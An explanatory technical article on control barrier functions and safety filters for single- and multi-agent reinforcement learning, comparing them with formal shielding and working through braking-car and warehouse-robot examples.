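# Control barrier functions for safe multi-agent learning, compared with formal shielding

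## What a safety filter does for agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. The method suits robots, vehicles and drones whose behaviour is hard to write down by hand, but a drone can crash if the program tries a bad action. A safety filter sits between the learning program and the machine. It checks each action before the machine carries it out, and changes any that would be unsafe.

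Two fields of research build such filters. Control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, supplies control barrier functions, which work on quantities that vary continuously, such as position and speed. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, supplies shields, which work on finite models and on rules written in a logic of time. (Roboticists often use "shielding" for both, as Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, do in their survey; the narrower sense is the useful one for a comparison.)

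### Learning alone and learning in a team

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. An agent that always took the action it currently rates best could miss a better one, so it has to explore by taking actions whose consequences it does not yet know. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) traces much of the danger to exploration, because an agent may do something unsafe on the way to a higher reward. Early crashes are harmless in a simulator, but a simulator never matches the real machine exactly, so the policy faces conditions it was not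 trained on as soon as it is deployed.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn in one environment, usually modeled as a Markov game. The joint state describes the whole environment, including every agent's position and speed, the obstacles and the goals. Each agent chooses its own action, and these actions together form the joint action. The next joint state depends on the current joint state and the joint action. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) uses a constrained version that adds costs for each agent and a limit on each cost.

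A deployed agent rarely knows the joint state. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), agent $i$ sees only what lies within a sensing radius $R$, and its policy has to choose an action from that local observation. A common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the algorithm uses the joint state and other global information during training but produces policies that need only local observations once deployed.

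Learning is harder with several agents because each agent's environment includes the others. When one agent changes its policy, it changes the problem the rest are trying to solve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this difficulty the focus of its chapter on multi-agent learning. Treating the whole team as a single agent that chooses a joint action requires a central controller that knows every agent's state, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

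When several agents act at once, whether one agent's action is safe can also depend on what the others do. Garg and colleagues separate safety properties that can be checked for one agent by itself, such as keeping clear of a wall, from properties of the team, such as the distance between two agents. For example, two warehouse robots face each other in a narrow aisle, 2 metres apart, and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Each can roll forward by up to 0.8 metres in one time step. If the left robot rolls 0.8 metres and the right one waits, the gap is 1.2 metres, which is safe. If both roll 0.8 metres, the gap is 0.4 metres, which breaks the rule even though the left robot did the same thing as before. The rule permits any pair of steps that add up to at most 1 metre, and no list of safe steps for the left robot alone can express that. Limiting each robot to 0.5 metres satisfies the rule, but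 it also forbids the safe case in which one rolls 0.8 metres and the other waits.

### Why a penalty for collisions is not enough

Subtracting points for collisions does not guarantee that agents will learn to avoid them. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 extra points and ends in a collision once in a thousand runs, and the designer has set the penalty at 1,000 points. Collisions then reduce the reward by an average of 1 point per run, so a policy that maximises average reward takes the shortcut. More training will not change this, because the policy is already optimal for its reward. A penalty above 5,000 points would make such a policy avoid the shortcut, but the designer would need to know the probability of a collision beforehand to calculate that threshold.

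*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a deterministic system, under mild assumptions, there is a finite penalty for failure at or above which every optimal controller avoids failure from every state where failure is avoidable. But training produces only approximately optimal controllers, and the paper does not address approximation error. It also points out that one often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that an arbitrarily large one can spoil exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. Nor does the theorem guarantee safety before training reaches the optimum, and an agent that learns from penalties has to experience collisions to learn to avoid them.

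*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) shows this trade-off in simulated teams trained with penalty weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. Teams trained with the lightest penalty generally performed the task well but often violated the safety constraints, while those trained with the heaviest were safer but performed badly. In a corridor task with three goals, the lightly penalised team left one agent behind, and the heavily penalised team did not pursue the goals at all. The paper argues for its own method, so its baseline results warrant some caution, but the sensitivity to the weight is what the theory would predict.

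A more careful approach keeps the reward as it is and adds a constraint on the average violation. This does not protect every state, because comfortable margins in many states can offset a violation in one. Setting the permitted violation to zero solves this in theory, but it can make training unstable. The popular algorithms multiply the violation by a weight that they adjust during training, and with this setting the weight can only go up if violations can never be negative. Training was unstable for this reason in the experiments on both methods by Zhang and colleagues.

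### Safe now, and safe from now on

A safety filter must keep an agent out of failure states and also out of states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs $v^2/2a = 2$ metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from a rack, in an aisle too narrow to steer away, it hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the rack. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that flies towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

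The constraint set contains every state that violates no constraint at the current moment. A state is recoverable if some course of action from it avoids failure forever. Every recoverable state is in the constraint set, but some states in the constraint set are not recoverable, as the robot at 1.5 metres shows. Massiani and colleagues call the set of all recoverable states the "viability kernel". A trajectory that leaves this set ends in failure within finite time.

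A safe set, in the definition of Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, is a part of the constraint set that the system can always manage to stay inside: from each state in the set, some sequence of controls keeps the system in the set. That is control invariance, and it is a fact about what the machine could do. Forward invariance is a fact about what it will do: with a particular controller in charge, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there. A filter turns the one into the other, by refusing the actions that lead out. It need not examine the infinite future in order to do so. If every step that begins inside the set also ends inside it, induction takes care of the rest. (On a real machine one must also make sure that nothing goes wrong between two steps.)

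A safe set can be valid but almost useless. Hsu and colleagues note that, among fixed obstacles, the positions in which a robot stands still without touching anything form a safe set, and the robot can stay in it by never moving. Finding a set large enough to work in is the hard part. The largest safe set contains every recoverable state, and a filter built on it would overrule an action only if it would immediately take the system out of that set.

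For a team, whether a state is recoverable depends on what is assumed about the other agents. Suppose the two warehouse robots are 5 metres apart and driving at each other, each at 2 metres per second and with the same brakes. If both brake at once, each travels 2 metres and they stop 1 metre apart. If only one brakes, they collide, even if it then reverses as hard as it can. A filter that commands both robots can therefore treat the state as recoverable, but a filter that commands only one, and must allow for anything the other might do, cannot. The second filter has to treat the other robot's motion as a disturbance, alongside wind and worn motors, so its safe set is smaller.

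### Masking, replacing and projecting

Wang and colleagues divide a safety filter into three parts: a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when the action fails the check. The proposed action, which is the learned policy's output before filtering, is called the nominal action.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the interventions into three classes. All three use a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the filter can verify action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The robots in the aisle, which are 2 metres apart with a limit of 0.5 metres per step, serve as an example.

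Action masking works before the policy chooses. It removes every unverified action from the menu and scales up the probabilities of the rest:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\ \text{verified}} \pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

If the policy gives probability 0.6 to a step of 0.8 metres, 0.3 to a step of 0.4 metres and 0.1 to waiting, the mask removes the long step and rescales the other probabilities to 0.75 for the short step and 0.25 for waiting. This is easy when there are only a few actions. With continuous actions, the filter has to describe the whole region of verified actions and map the policy's output into it, which can be difficult or needlessly restrictive if the region has an awkward shape.

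Action replacement lets the policy choose any action, then passes a verified nominal action through unchanged and replaces any other with a safe one. The replacement may be drawn at random from the verified actions or come from a fallback controller. It need not resemble what the policy proposed. For example, if the policy proposes rolling 0.8 metres, the robot might wait instead.

Action projection also acts after the choice, but it looks for the verified action closest to the nominal one:

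$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\tilde a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\tilde a)=1.$$

Projection changes the 0.8 metres to 0.5. It needs a sensible measure of distance between actions, which exists for accelerations but may not for a set of actions such as "left, right, wait". This is one reason filters with barrier functions usually project actions, while shields, which have finite sets of actions, usually mask or replace them.

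A safety filter lets an agent learn its task without also having to learn safety. Hsu and colleagues show that, with an ideal filter, a learning algorithm can leave safety out of account, and the best policy it can find through the filter is as good as the best policy for the original problem with the safety condition included. Exploration is safe from the first trial because the filter does not depend on what the agent has learned. By contrast, unfiltered agents in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark kept violating the safety limits after their reward had levelled off.

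A safety filter needs a model of the system in advance, covering all behaviour relevant to safety, so that $\varphi$ can verify actions. Every safe state must also have at least one verified action for the filter to mask down to, substitute or project onto. Because the filter permits only actions it can verify, it may block many that are safe.

### What a claim of safety can mean

Papers on safe learning use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength. The strongest is a guarantee that, in every run, $x_k \notin F$ at every step $k$ for every sequence of disturbances in $D$, where $F$ is the set of failure states and $D$ is the set of disturbances the designer allows for. Even this guarantee is not absolute. Hsu and colleagues tie it to an operational design domain, a written set of conditions under which the system has to work, including the behaviour of nearby agents. Engineers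 sometimes have to weaken the requirement itself. A stopped robot cannot prevent another from driving into it, so they often prove only that the robot will not be at fault for a collision.

A probabilistic guarantee allows failure with some small probability $\delta$, so that $P(x_k \notin F \text{ for all } k) \ge 1-\delta$. The same figure is a much weaker guarantee if it covers each step separately rather than the whole run, so it is worth checking which is meant. If the steps are independent, a controller that is safe with probability 99.99% at each step and takes ten steps a second has less than a 3% chance of getting through an hour without failure. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, where rare events matter most.

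A measured collision rate (or its complement, the safety rate) describes only the runs in the experiment. In the epigraph-form experiments, Zhang and colleagues define the safety rate as the share of agents that stay safe for an entire run. They trained a policy with 8 agents, and when they tested it with 512, the safety rate was still 99.5%. At that rate, two or three of the 512 agents broke the constraint in an average run. In a hardware test, three small drones crossed a corridor without a failure from all 16 starting positions. If the 16 trials are treated as independent, a true failure rate as high as 17% is still compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

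Zhang and colleagues prove that any policy is safe if it satisfies a discrete barrier condition at every state. They then train neural networks to satisfy the condition and report safety rates near 100%. They concede that meeting the condition at every state is hard to achieve by learning, so the evidence for the trained networks' safety is the measured rates rather than the theorem.

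## How a control barrier function filters one agent's actions

A barrier condition limits how fast an agent may use up its safety margin. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) developed the form of the method that most later work uses. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys the theory and its uses in walking robots and cars. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to an F-16 jet.

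### From a safe set to a limit on the action

The method needs a model of the machine in the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot x$ is its rate of change and $u$ is the action. The drift $f(x)$ describes how the state would change if the action were zero, and $g(x)$ converts the action into further change. Control theorists call such a model control-affine, because at any fixed state the rate of change is a constant plus a term proportional to the action. Many vehicles and robots fit this form when the action is a force, a torque or an acceleration. The theory also assumes that $f$ and $g$ are locally Lipschitz, which roughly means that they have no jumps or infinitely steep slopes, so each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory.

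The designer describes the safe set with a function $h$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The safe set is then every state with $h(x)\ge 0$, and one can read $h$ as a safety margin. As the machine moves, the chain rule gives the rate at which the margin changes:

$$\dot h = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u, \qquad L_f h = \nabla h\cdot f,\quad L_g h = \nabla h\cdot g.$$

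$L_f h$ is the rate of change of $h$ due to the drift, and $L_g h$ is the rate of change per unit of action. Both are fixed once the state is known.

In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a set of this kind is forward invariant exactly when $\dot h\ge 0$ everywhere on its edge, provided that the gradient of $h$ is not zero there. This condition does not restrict the controller before the state reaches the edge, but a controller that waits until $h=0$ has to change its command abruptly and may chatter, flipping rapidly between two commands. Earlier barrier methods required $\dot h\ge 0$ throughout the set. Guerrier and colleagues consider this too restrictive because the margin can then never shrink, so a car 100 metres from a wall could not move any closer to it.

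The modern condition lies between the two:

$$\dot h + \alpha(h)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Deep inside the set $\alpha(h)$ is large, so the margin may shrink quickly. Near the edge it may shrink only slowly, and on the edge it may not shrink at all. A function $h$ is a control barrier function (CBF) if some such $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\sup_{u\in U}\big[L_f h(x)+L_g h(x)\,u\big]\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

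at every state in a region $D$ that contains the safe set. Here $U$ contains the actions that the machine can actually carry out, and the supremum is the best rate of change that any of them can achieve.

### Why the condition keeps the state in the set

On the edge of the set $\alpha(h)=0$, so the condition reduces to Nagumo's $\dot h\ge 0$ and the state cannot cross. With a linear function $\alpha(h)=\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is now a positive constant, one can prove more with a line of calculus:

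$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t}h\big)=e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h+\alpha h\big)\ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(t)\ \ge\ h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

The margin can shrink towards zero but never below it. If it starts at 10 metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, at least 1.35 metres remain after two seconds.

The theorem in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues shows that any Lipschitz continuous controller that always picks an action satisfying the CBF condition makes the safe set forward invariant. If the state starts outside the set but within $D$, the controller drives it back towards the set. Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on its edge, and some controller can keep the system inside, then $h$ satisfies the CBF condition on that set for some $\alpha$. This converse can fail for unbounded sets. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues constructs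 a two-dimensional system with an unbounded forward invariant set for which no $\alpha$ works.

Older papers, and some recent ones, use a reciprocal barrier such as $B=1/h$, which grows to infinity at the edge of the set, hence the name "barrier". It gives a similar guarantee inside the set, but its very large values are hard for an onboard computer to handle, and it is no use once the state has left the set. The version that goes to zero at the edge also produced smoother commands in the cruise-control simulations of the 2016 paper.

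### Picking the nearest permitted action

At each state the barrier condition permits some actions and excludes others. The filter takes the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$ from the learned policy and solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u\in U}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_f h(x)+L_g h(x)\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

This is action projection, where an action counts as safe if it satisfies the barrier condition. The model is control-affine, so the constraint is linear in $u$. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program (QP), which standard software solves quickly. Each additional barrier, such as one for another obstacle, adds one linear constraint.

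With a single barrier and no limits on the action, the answer has a formula. Let $c=L_f h+L_g h\,u_{\text{nom}}+\alpha(h)$ be the amount by which the nominal action satisfies the condition. Then

$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}}+\frac{\max(0,-c)}{\|L_g h\|^2}\,L_g h^{\top}.$$

If $c$ is zero or positive, the nominal action passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves it in the direction that raises $\dot h$ most, just far enough to meet the condition.

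Ames and colleagues originally included a performance goal, such as reaching a cruising speed, as a soft constraint in the same QP, to be relaxed whenever it conflicted with safety. In reinforcement learning, the policy's nominal action replaces that goal.

The invariance theorem requires the filtered action to vary continuously with the state. The 2016 paper proves this for its QP when the action is unlimited and $L_g h$ is never zero inside the safe set, but notes that continuity is not guaranteed once the QP limits the action.

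### A car braking for an obstacle

Consider a car 20 metres from a stationary obstacle, travelling at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The state is the gap $d$ and the speed $v$, and the action is the acceleration $a$, so $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=a$. Full braking from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2\cdot5)$ metres. A natural margin is the gap that would be left if the car braked fully from now on:

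$$h = d-\frac{v^2}{10} = 20-10 = 10\ \text{m}.$$

Ames and colleagues use a barrier of the same form for lane keeping, where the gap is the distance to the edge of the lane and the limit is on sideways acceleration instead of braking.

Differentiating gives $\dot h=-v-\tfrac{v}{5}a$, which is $-10-2a$ at this state. With a linear $\alpha$ the condition becomes

$$-10-2a+10\alpha\ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a\le 5\alpha-5.$$

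If $\alpha=1$, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, and if $\alpha=0.5$, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² and $\alpha=1$, then $c=-10-4+10=-4$, and the formula above returns $2+\tfrac{4}{4}(-2)=0$.

When the car is moving forwards, the limit is $a\le 5\alpha h/v-5$. Full braking, $a=-5$, satisfies this limit whenever $h\ge 0$, because it makes $\dot h$ zero. On the edge of the safe set, where $h=0$, the condition permits nothing milder than full braking.

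The choice of $\alpha$ does not change the safe set. It regulates how early the filter intervenes and how quickly the car may approach the edge. A car cruising at 10 m/s has to start braking when $h=v/\alpha$, so the gap at which this happens depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ (per second) | Highest acceleration allowed at 20 m and 10 m/s | Gap at which a car cruising at 10 m/s must start to brake |
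|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 | 0 m/s² | 20 m |
| 2 | +5 m/s² | 15 m |

As $\alpha$ grows, the distance at which a car travelling at 10 m/s must start braking approaches 10 metres, where it can stop in time only by braking fully. A small $\alpha$ gives a smooth ride but blocks a lot of safe driving. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, the car may not cruise at 10 m/s within 30 metres of an obstacle, even though it could stop in 10. A large $\alpha$ leaves the policy more freedom but requires harder braking later.

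### Why the plain gap fails, and how to repair it

The simpler barrier $h=d$, the gap itself, would not let the filter constrain the acceleration, because $\dot h=-v$ does not contain it. The condition becomes $-v+\alpha d\ge 0$, which the filter cannot influence at that moment. With $\alpha=1$ and a speed of 10 m/s, every acceleration satisfies the condition if the gap is at least 10 metres, and none does if the gap is smaller.

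The relative degree of $h$ is the number of times one must differentiate $h$ before the action appears. For the gap, it is two, because $\ddot d=-a$. The same difficulty arises whenever a constraint is on position and the action is a force or an acceleration, as on most robots. The stopping-distance barrier avoids this difficulty by including the speed.

Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, offer a general repair, the high-order CBF. For relative degree two, it builds a chain of functions:

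$$\psi_0=h,\qquad \psi_1=\dot\psi_0+\alpha_1(\psi_0),\qquad \psi_2=\dot\psi_1+\alpha_2(\psi_1)\ge 0.$$

The action appears in $\psi_2$, so the filter can enforce the last inequality. By the same argument as before, this keeps $\psi_1$ from falling below zero, and $\psi_1\ge 0$ is the ordinary barrier condition for $h$. A constraint with relative degree $m$ needs $m$ such steps. The theorem shows that the set of states where $\psi_0,\dots,\psi_{m-1}$ are all nonnegative is forward invariant. This set is usually smaller than the set where $h\ge 0$.

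With $h=d$ and linear functions with the same coefficient $k$, the condition for the car is

$$a\ \le\ k^2 d-2kv.$$

The car must also start with $\psi_1\ge 0$, which means $v\le kd$, so $k$ has to be at least 0.5 at 20 metres and 10 m/s. Xiao and Belta point out that sometimes no coefficient works: a car that already touches the obstacle and is still moving forwards has $h=0$ and $\dot h<0$, which makes $\psi_1$ negative for every $k$. (The version with linear functions is older and goes by the name "exponential CBF". The 2019 overview describes how to choose its coefficients with standard methods for linear feedback.)

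The chain does not account for braking strength. With $k=1$, the car at 20 metres may hold its speed at first. If it then brakes no harder than the limit requires, its braking peaks at 3.7 m/s² one second later. With $k=2$, it may cruise at 10 m/s until the gap is 10 metres. At that point only immediate full braking can prevent a collision, but the condition does not yet require any braking. Less than 0.2 seconds later it requires more than the available 5 m/s², and the required braking would peak at 7.4 m/s². Even $k=1$ fails at higher speeds, since a car that cruises at 30 m/s up to its limit would need to brake at 11 m/s².

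Xiao and Belta handle this conflict by multiplying each $\alpha_i$ by a small positive constant $p$, which makes the filter intervene earlier. They simulate a car that starts 100 metres behind a slower one and must keep at least 10 metres away. To keep the car within its braking limit, $p=1$ was small enough when the $\alpha_i$ were linear, and $p=0.02$ was small enough when they were quadratic. Their QP does not include the braking limit, so the limit held in this experiment because $p$ was tuned.

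The gap also depends on the shape of the functions. After 15 simulated seconds, it exceeded the required 10 metres by 2 centimetres with a square-root function in the chain, 4 centimetres with linear functions and 15.7 metres with quadratic ones. A quadratic function is nearly flat around zero, so the margin can shrink only very slowly once it is small.

### Candidate and valid barriers

A function that is positive in states that look safe is a candidate CBF. It counts as a valid CBF only once someone has proved that, at every state in the safe set, at least one action within the machine's real limits satisfies the barrier condition. A candidate may work well in practice, but the invariance theorem does not apply to it. The QP may also have no solution, in which case the filter needs a fallback, such as switching to a backup policy.

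The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues shows that whether a CBF is valid depends on the limits on the control input. Their cruise control example requires a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of travel, so $h=d-1.8v$, where $d$ is the gap and $v$ is the car's speed. This is a valid CBF if the wheels can apply unlimited force, because strong enough braking always raises $h$ fast enough. In simulation, the car kept its distance but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration. The paper then limits braking to a quarter of gravity and replaces the barrier with one based on the stopping distances of both cars. An appendix shows case by case that full braking satisfies the CBF condition for a simplified form of the new barrier.

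The headway rule also fails when the car with 5 m/s² brakes approaches a stationary obstacle. At 30 m/s and a gap of 54 metres, $h$ is zero, so the state counts as safe under the rule, but the car needs 90 metres to stop. Under full braking $\dot h=-v+9$, which is negative at any speed above 9 m/s, so above that speed no action satisfies the condition on the edge of the safe set.

Authors do not always use "valid" this strictly. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent a candidate barrier for obstacles, built from $\sqrt{2a_{\max}(\text{distance}-d_s)}$ minus the speed of approach, where $d_s$ is the required clearance. It calls the barrier valid if the chosen action satisfies both the barrier constraint and the acceleration limit. Validity then depends on the action found at the time,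 whereas the definition requires a proof beforehand that such an action exists at every state. The proof is easy for an agent heading straight at one obstacle, because full braking always works. With several obstacles, there may be a suitable action for each but no single action that suits them all. The definition of a high-order CBF in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) includes the existence requirement explicitly, through a supremum over allowed actions.

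The 2019 overview gives a recipe for valid barriers. Let $\rho(x)$ measure safety at the current moment, and choose a fixed evasive manoeuvre, such as swerving or full braking. Define

$$h(x)=\inf_{\tau\ge 0}\ \rho\big(\phi(\tau,x)\big),$$

where $\phi(\tau,x)$ is the state after $\tau$ seconds of the manoeuvre. The value of $h$ is the worst moment that the manoeuvre would bring. Under smoothness conditions, and provided that the worst moment corresponds to a unique state, $h$ is a CBF and the manoeuvre always satisfies its condition. If $\rho$ is the gap and the manoeuvre is full braking, the formula yields $d-v^2/10$, the barrier from the example.

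For a complicated machine, such a formula may not exist. The designer can simulate the manoeuvre instead, but the QP also needs the gradient of $h$, which takes a lot of computation to approximate when there are many state variables. If the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can search for a polynomial $h$ together with a proof that it is valid. The search works by writing certain expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) uses this technique. Other researchers train a neural network to act as $h$, but the network is only a candidate until someone verifies it.

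### Filters that act in steps

The invariance theorem assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but a computer reads the sensors, solves the QP and holds the resulting action until the next reading. Xiao and Belta's simulations do this every 0.1 seconds. The state changes between readings, so the held action may stop satisfying the condition.

For example, suppose a car is standing 2 centimetres from the obstacle. At zero speed, $\dot h=-v-\tfrac{v}{5}a$ is zero for every $a$, so the continuous condition sets no limit on acceleration. If the policy proposes 5 m/s² and the filter holds that for 0.1 seconds, the car moves up to 2.5 centimetres, enough to hit the obstacle. A filter that updated continuously would have started limiting the acceleration as soon as the car moved.

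The loss is usually smaller. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, with $\alpha=2$, the condition permits an acceleration of 5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds at that acceleration, the car is still safe, but its margin is 7.95 metres, below the theorem's lower bound of $10e^{-0.2}=8.19$ metres. One remedy is to calculate the most that $\dot h+\alpha(h)$ can fall during a sampling interval and require it to be at least that large at each reading.

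Alternatively, the designer can write the condition in discrete time from the start. (*Discrete control barrier functions*, a 2017 conference paper cited in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023), applied this idea to the navigation of a two-legged robot.) If the model gives the next state directly, the filter requires

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1.$$

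The margin may lose at most a fraction $\lambda$ per step, so after $k$ steps it is at least $(1-\lambda)^k h(x_0)$. With $\lambda=1$ the filter only requires the next state to be safe, and a small $\lambda$ has the same effect as a small $\alpha$. For short steps of length $\tau$, the two conditions roughly agree when $\lambda=\alpha\tau$. This form suits reinforcement learning because simulators advance in steps.

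For the car at 20 metres and 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the next margin is

$$h(x_{k+1}) = 9-0.205a-0.001a^2.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the limit is $a\le 0$, the same as for $\alpha=1$ in continuous time. With $\lambda=0.2$, it is $a\le 4.77$ instead of 5, because the filter now accounts for the car's motion during the step. The car standing 2 centimetres from the obstacle may accelerate at no more than 0.37 m/s² with $\lambda=0.1$.

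In the discrete form, the condition is generally no longer linear in the action, as the $a^2$ term shows, so the filter may have to solve a harder problem than a QP. The filter also checks only the sampled states. A drone flying at 10 m/s moves 1 metre between readings taken every 0.1 seconds, so it could be half a metre in front of a thin pole at one reading and half a metre behind it at the next. The margin would be positive both times, even though the drone had flown through the pole.

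### Margins for disturbance and model error

Wind, slopes and worn brakes make the real machine behave differently from its model, but the barrier condition tolerates some of this error. Outside the safe set, the margin $h$ and $\alpha(h)$ are negative, so the condition requires the margin to rise. The 2019 overview notes that this drives the system back after noise or model error has pushed it out. If a persistent error lowers $\dot h$ by at most $\delta$, and $\alpha$ is linear with slope $a$, the margin can fall no further than $-\delta/a$.

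Both statements assume that some action can still satisfy the condition outside the set. The braking car has no such action, because it would have to brake harder than it can. At 10 m/s and $h=-1$ metre, with $\alpha=1$, it would have to brake at 5.5 m/s².

A robust barrier condition allows for the error in advance. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extended CBF theory to perturbed dynamics. In its simplest form, suppose the true dynamics are $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+w$, where the disturbance $w$ never exceeds $\bar w$ in size. The worst disturbance lowers $\dot h$ by $\|\nabla h\|\,\bar w$, so the filter requires

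$$L_f h(x)+L_g h(x)\,u\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))+\|\nabla h(x)\|\,\bar w.$$

Adding this term can turn a valid barrier into an invalid one. Suppose a downhill slope may add up to 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration. With the original barrier, the robust condition on the edge of the safe set is $a\le -5.5$, which is more braking than the car has. The designer must therefore assume only 4.5 m/s² of net braking and use $h=d-v^2/9$. Full braking then satisfies the robust condition everywhere in the new safe set. At the original state, $h$ is now 8.9 metres and the condition is $a\le 4\alpha-5$. With $\alpha=1$, the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more, whereas the original filter let it hold its speed.

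The effect of an error in $g$, by contrast, grows with the action. If the road is level but the brakes deliver between 90% and 100% of what the filter commands, full braking again guarantees at least 4.5 m/s², so the same barrier applies. With $\alpha=1$, the car needs to decelerate at 0.5 m/s² at the original state, so the filter must command 0.56 m/s² to guarantee that.

All of this depends on knowing a bound on the error. The guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds the bound, but a bound that is too large makes the filter sacrifice performance unnecessarily. For example, if a designer allows for 2 m/s² of extra acceleration on a road that never adds more than 0.5 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s² at the original state, where 1 m/s² is enough.

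## Dividing the barrier condition among many agents

A barrier that keeps two robots apart depends on the positions of both. The simplest is the distance between robots $i$ and $j$ minus the minimum separation $D_s$:

$$h_{ij}=\|p_i-p_j\|-D_s.$$

If each robot's action is its velocity, one differentiation is enough for the actions to appear. Let $n_{ij}$ be the unit vector that points from robot $j$ to robot $i$. With a linear $\alpha$, the barrier condition is

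$$n_{ij}\cdot u_i-n_{ij}\cdot u_j\ \ge\ -\alpha h_{ij}.$$

The left side is the speed at which the two robots move apart. Either robot can produce this speed, and the condition does not specify which one does.

### One filter for the whole team

A central computer that knows every robot's state can correct all the nominal actions together:

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|u_i-u_{i,\text{nom}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the barrier condition for every pair and } u_i\in U_i.$$

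This is still a QP, but it has $n(n-1)/2$ pair constraints, or 45 for ten robots and 4,950 for a hundred. The constraints also link robots that are far apart. If robot 1 has to make room for robot 2, and robot 2 for robot 3, the best action for robot 1 depends on robot 3's nominal action. At each control step, the computer therefore has to collect every robot's state and nominal action, solve the whole problem and send the results back.

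Garg and colleagues call such a system centralised. They call a system decentralised if its agents decide from their own sensor data without communicating, and distributed if the agents also exchange messages. They warn that other authors use the last two words interchangeably.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, start with the centralised filter and then develop decentralised versions. A safety barrier certificate is the set of linear constraints that the pair barriers place on the robots' actions. Wang et al. decentralise it by splitting each pair constraint into two local constraints, one per robot, that together imply the original.

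### Two robots on a line

Robots A and B face each other 3 metres apart and must keep at least 1 metre between them. Each controls its own velocity, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The margin is 2 metres, so if $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their speeds towards each other, the barrier condition is

$$v_A+v_B\ \le\ 2\ \text{m/s}.$$

An equal split gives each robot half of this budget, so $v_A\le 1$ and $v_B\le 1$. Adding the two limits recovers the joint condition. Neither robot needs to know the other's plan, provided it can measure the distance and the other stays within its limit.

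Like the fixed step limit in the warehouse aisle, the split costs some freedom: if A plans to drive at 2 m/s while B waits, the local filter slows A to 1 m/s. The two filters also treat a conflict differently:

| Nominal speeds of A and B (m/s) | After the centralised filter | After the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

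If B does not move and A always drives as fast as its filter allows, the margin shrinks as $2e^{-t}$ under the joint condition and as $2e^{-t/2}$ under the equal split. A gets within 1.5 metres of B after 1.4 seconds in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

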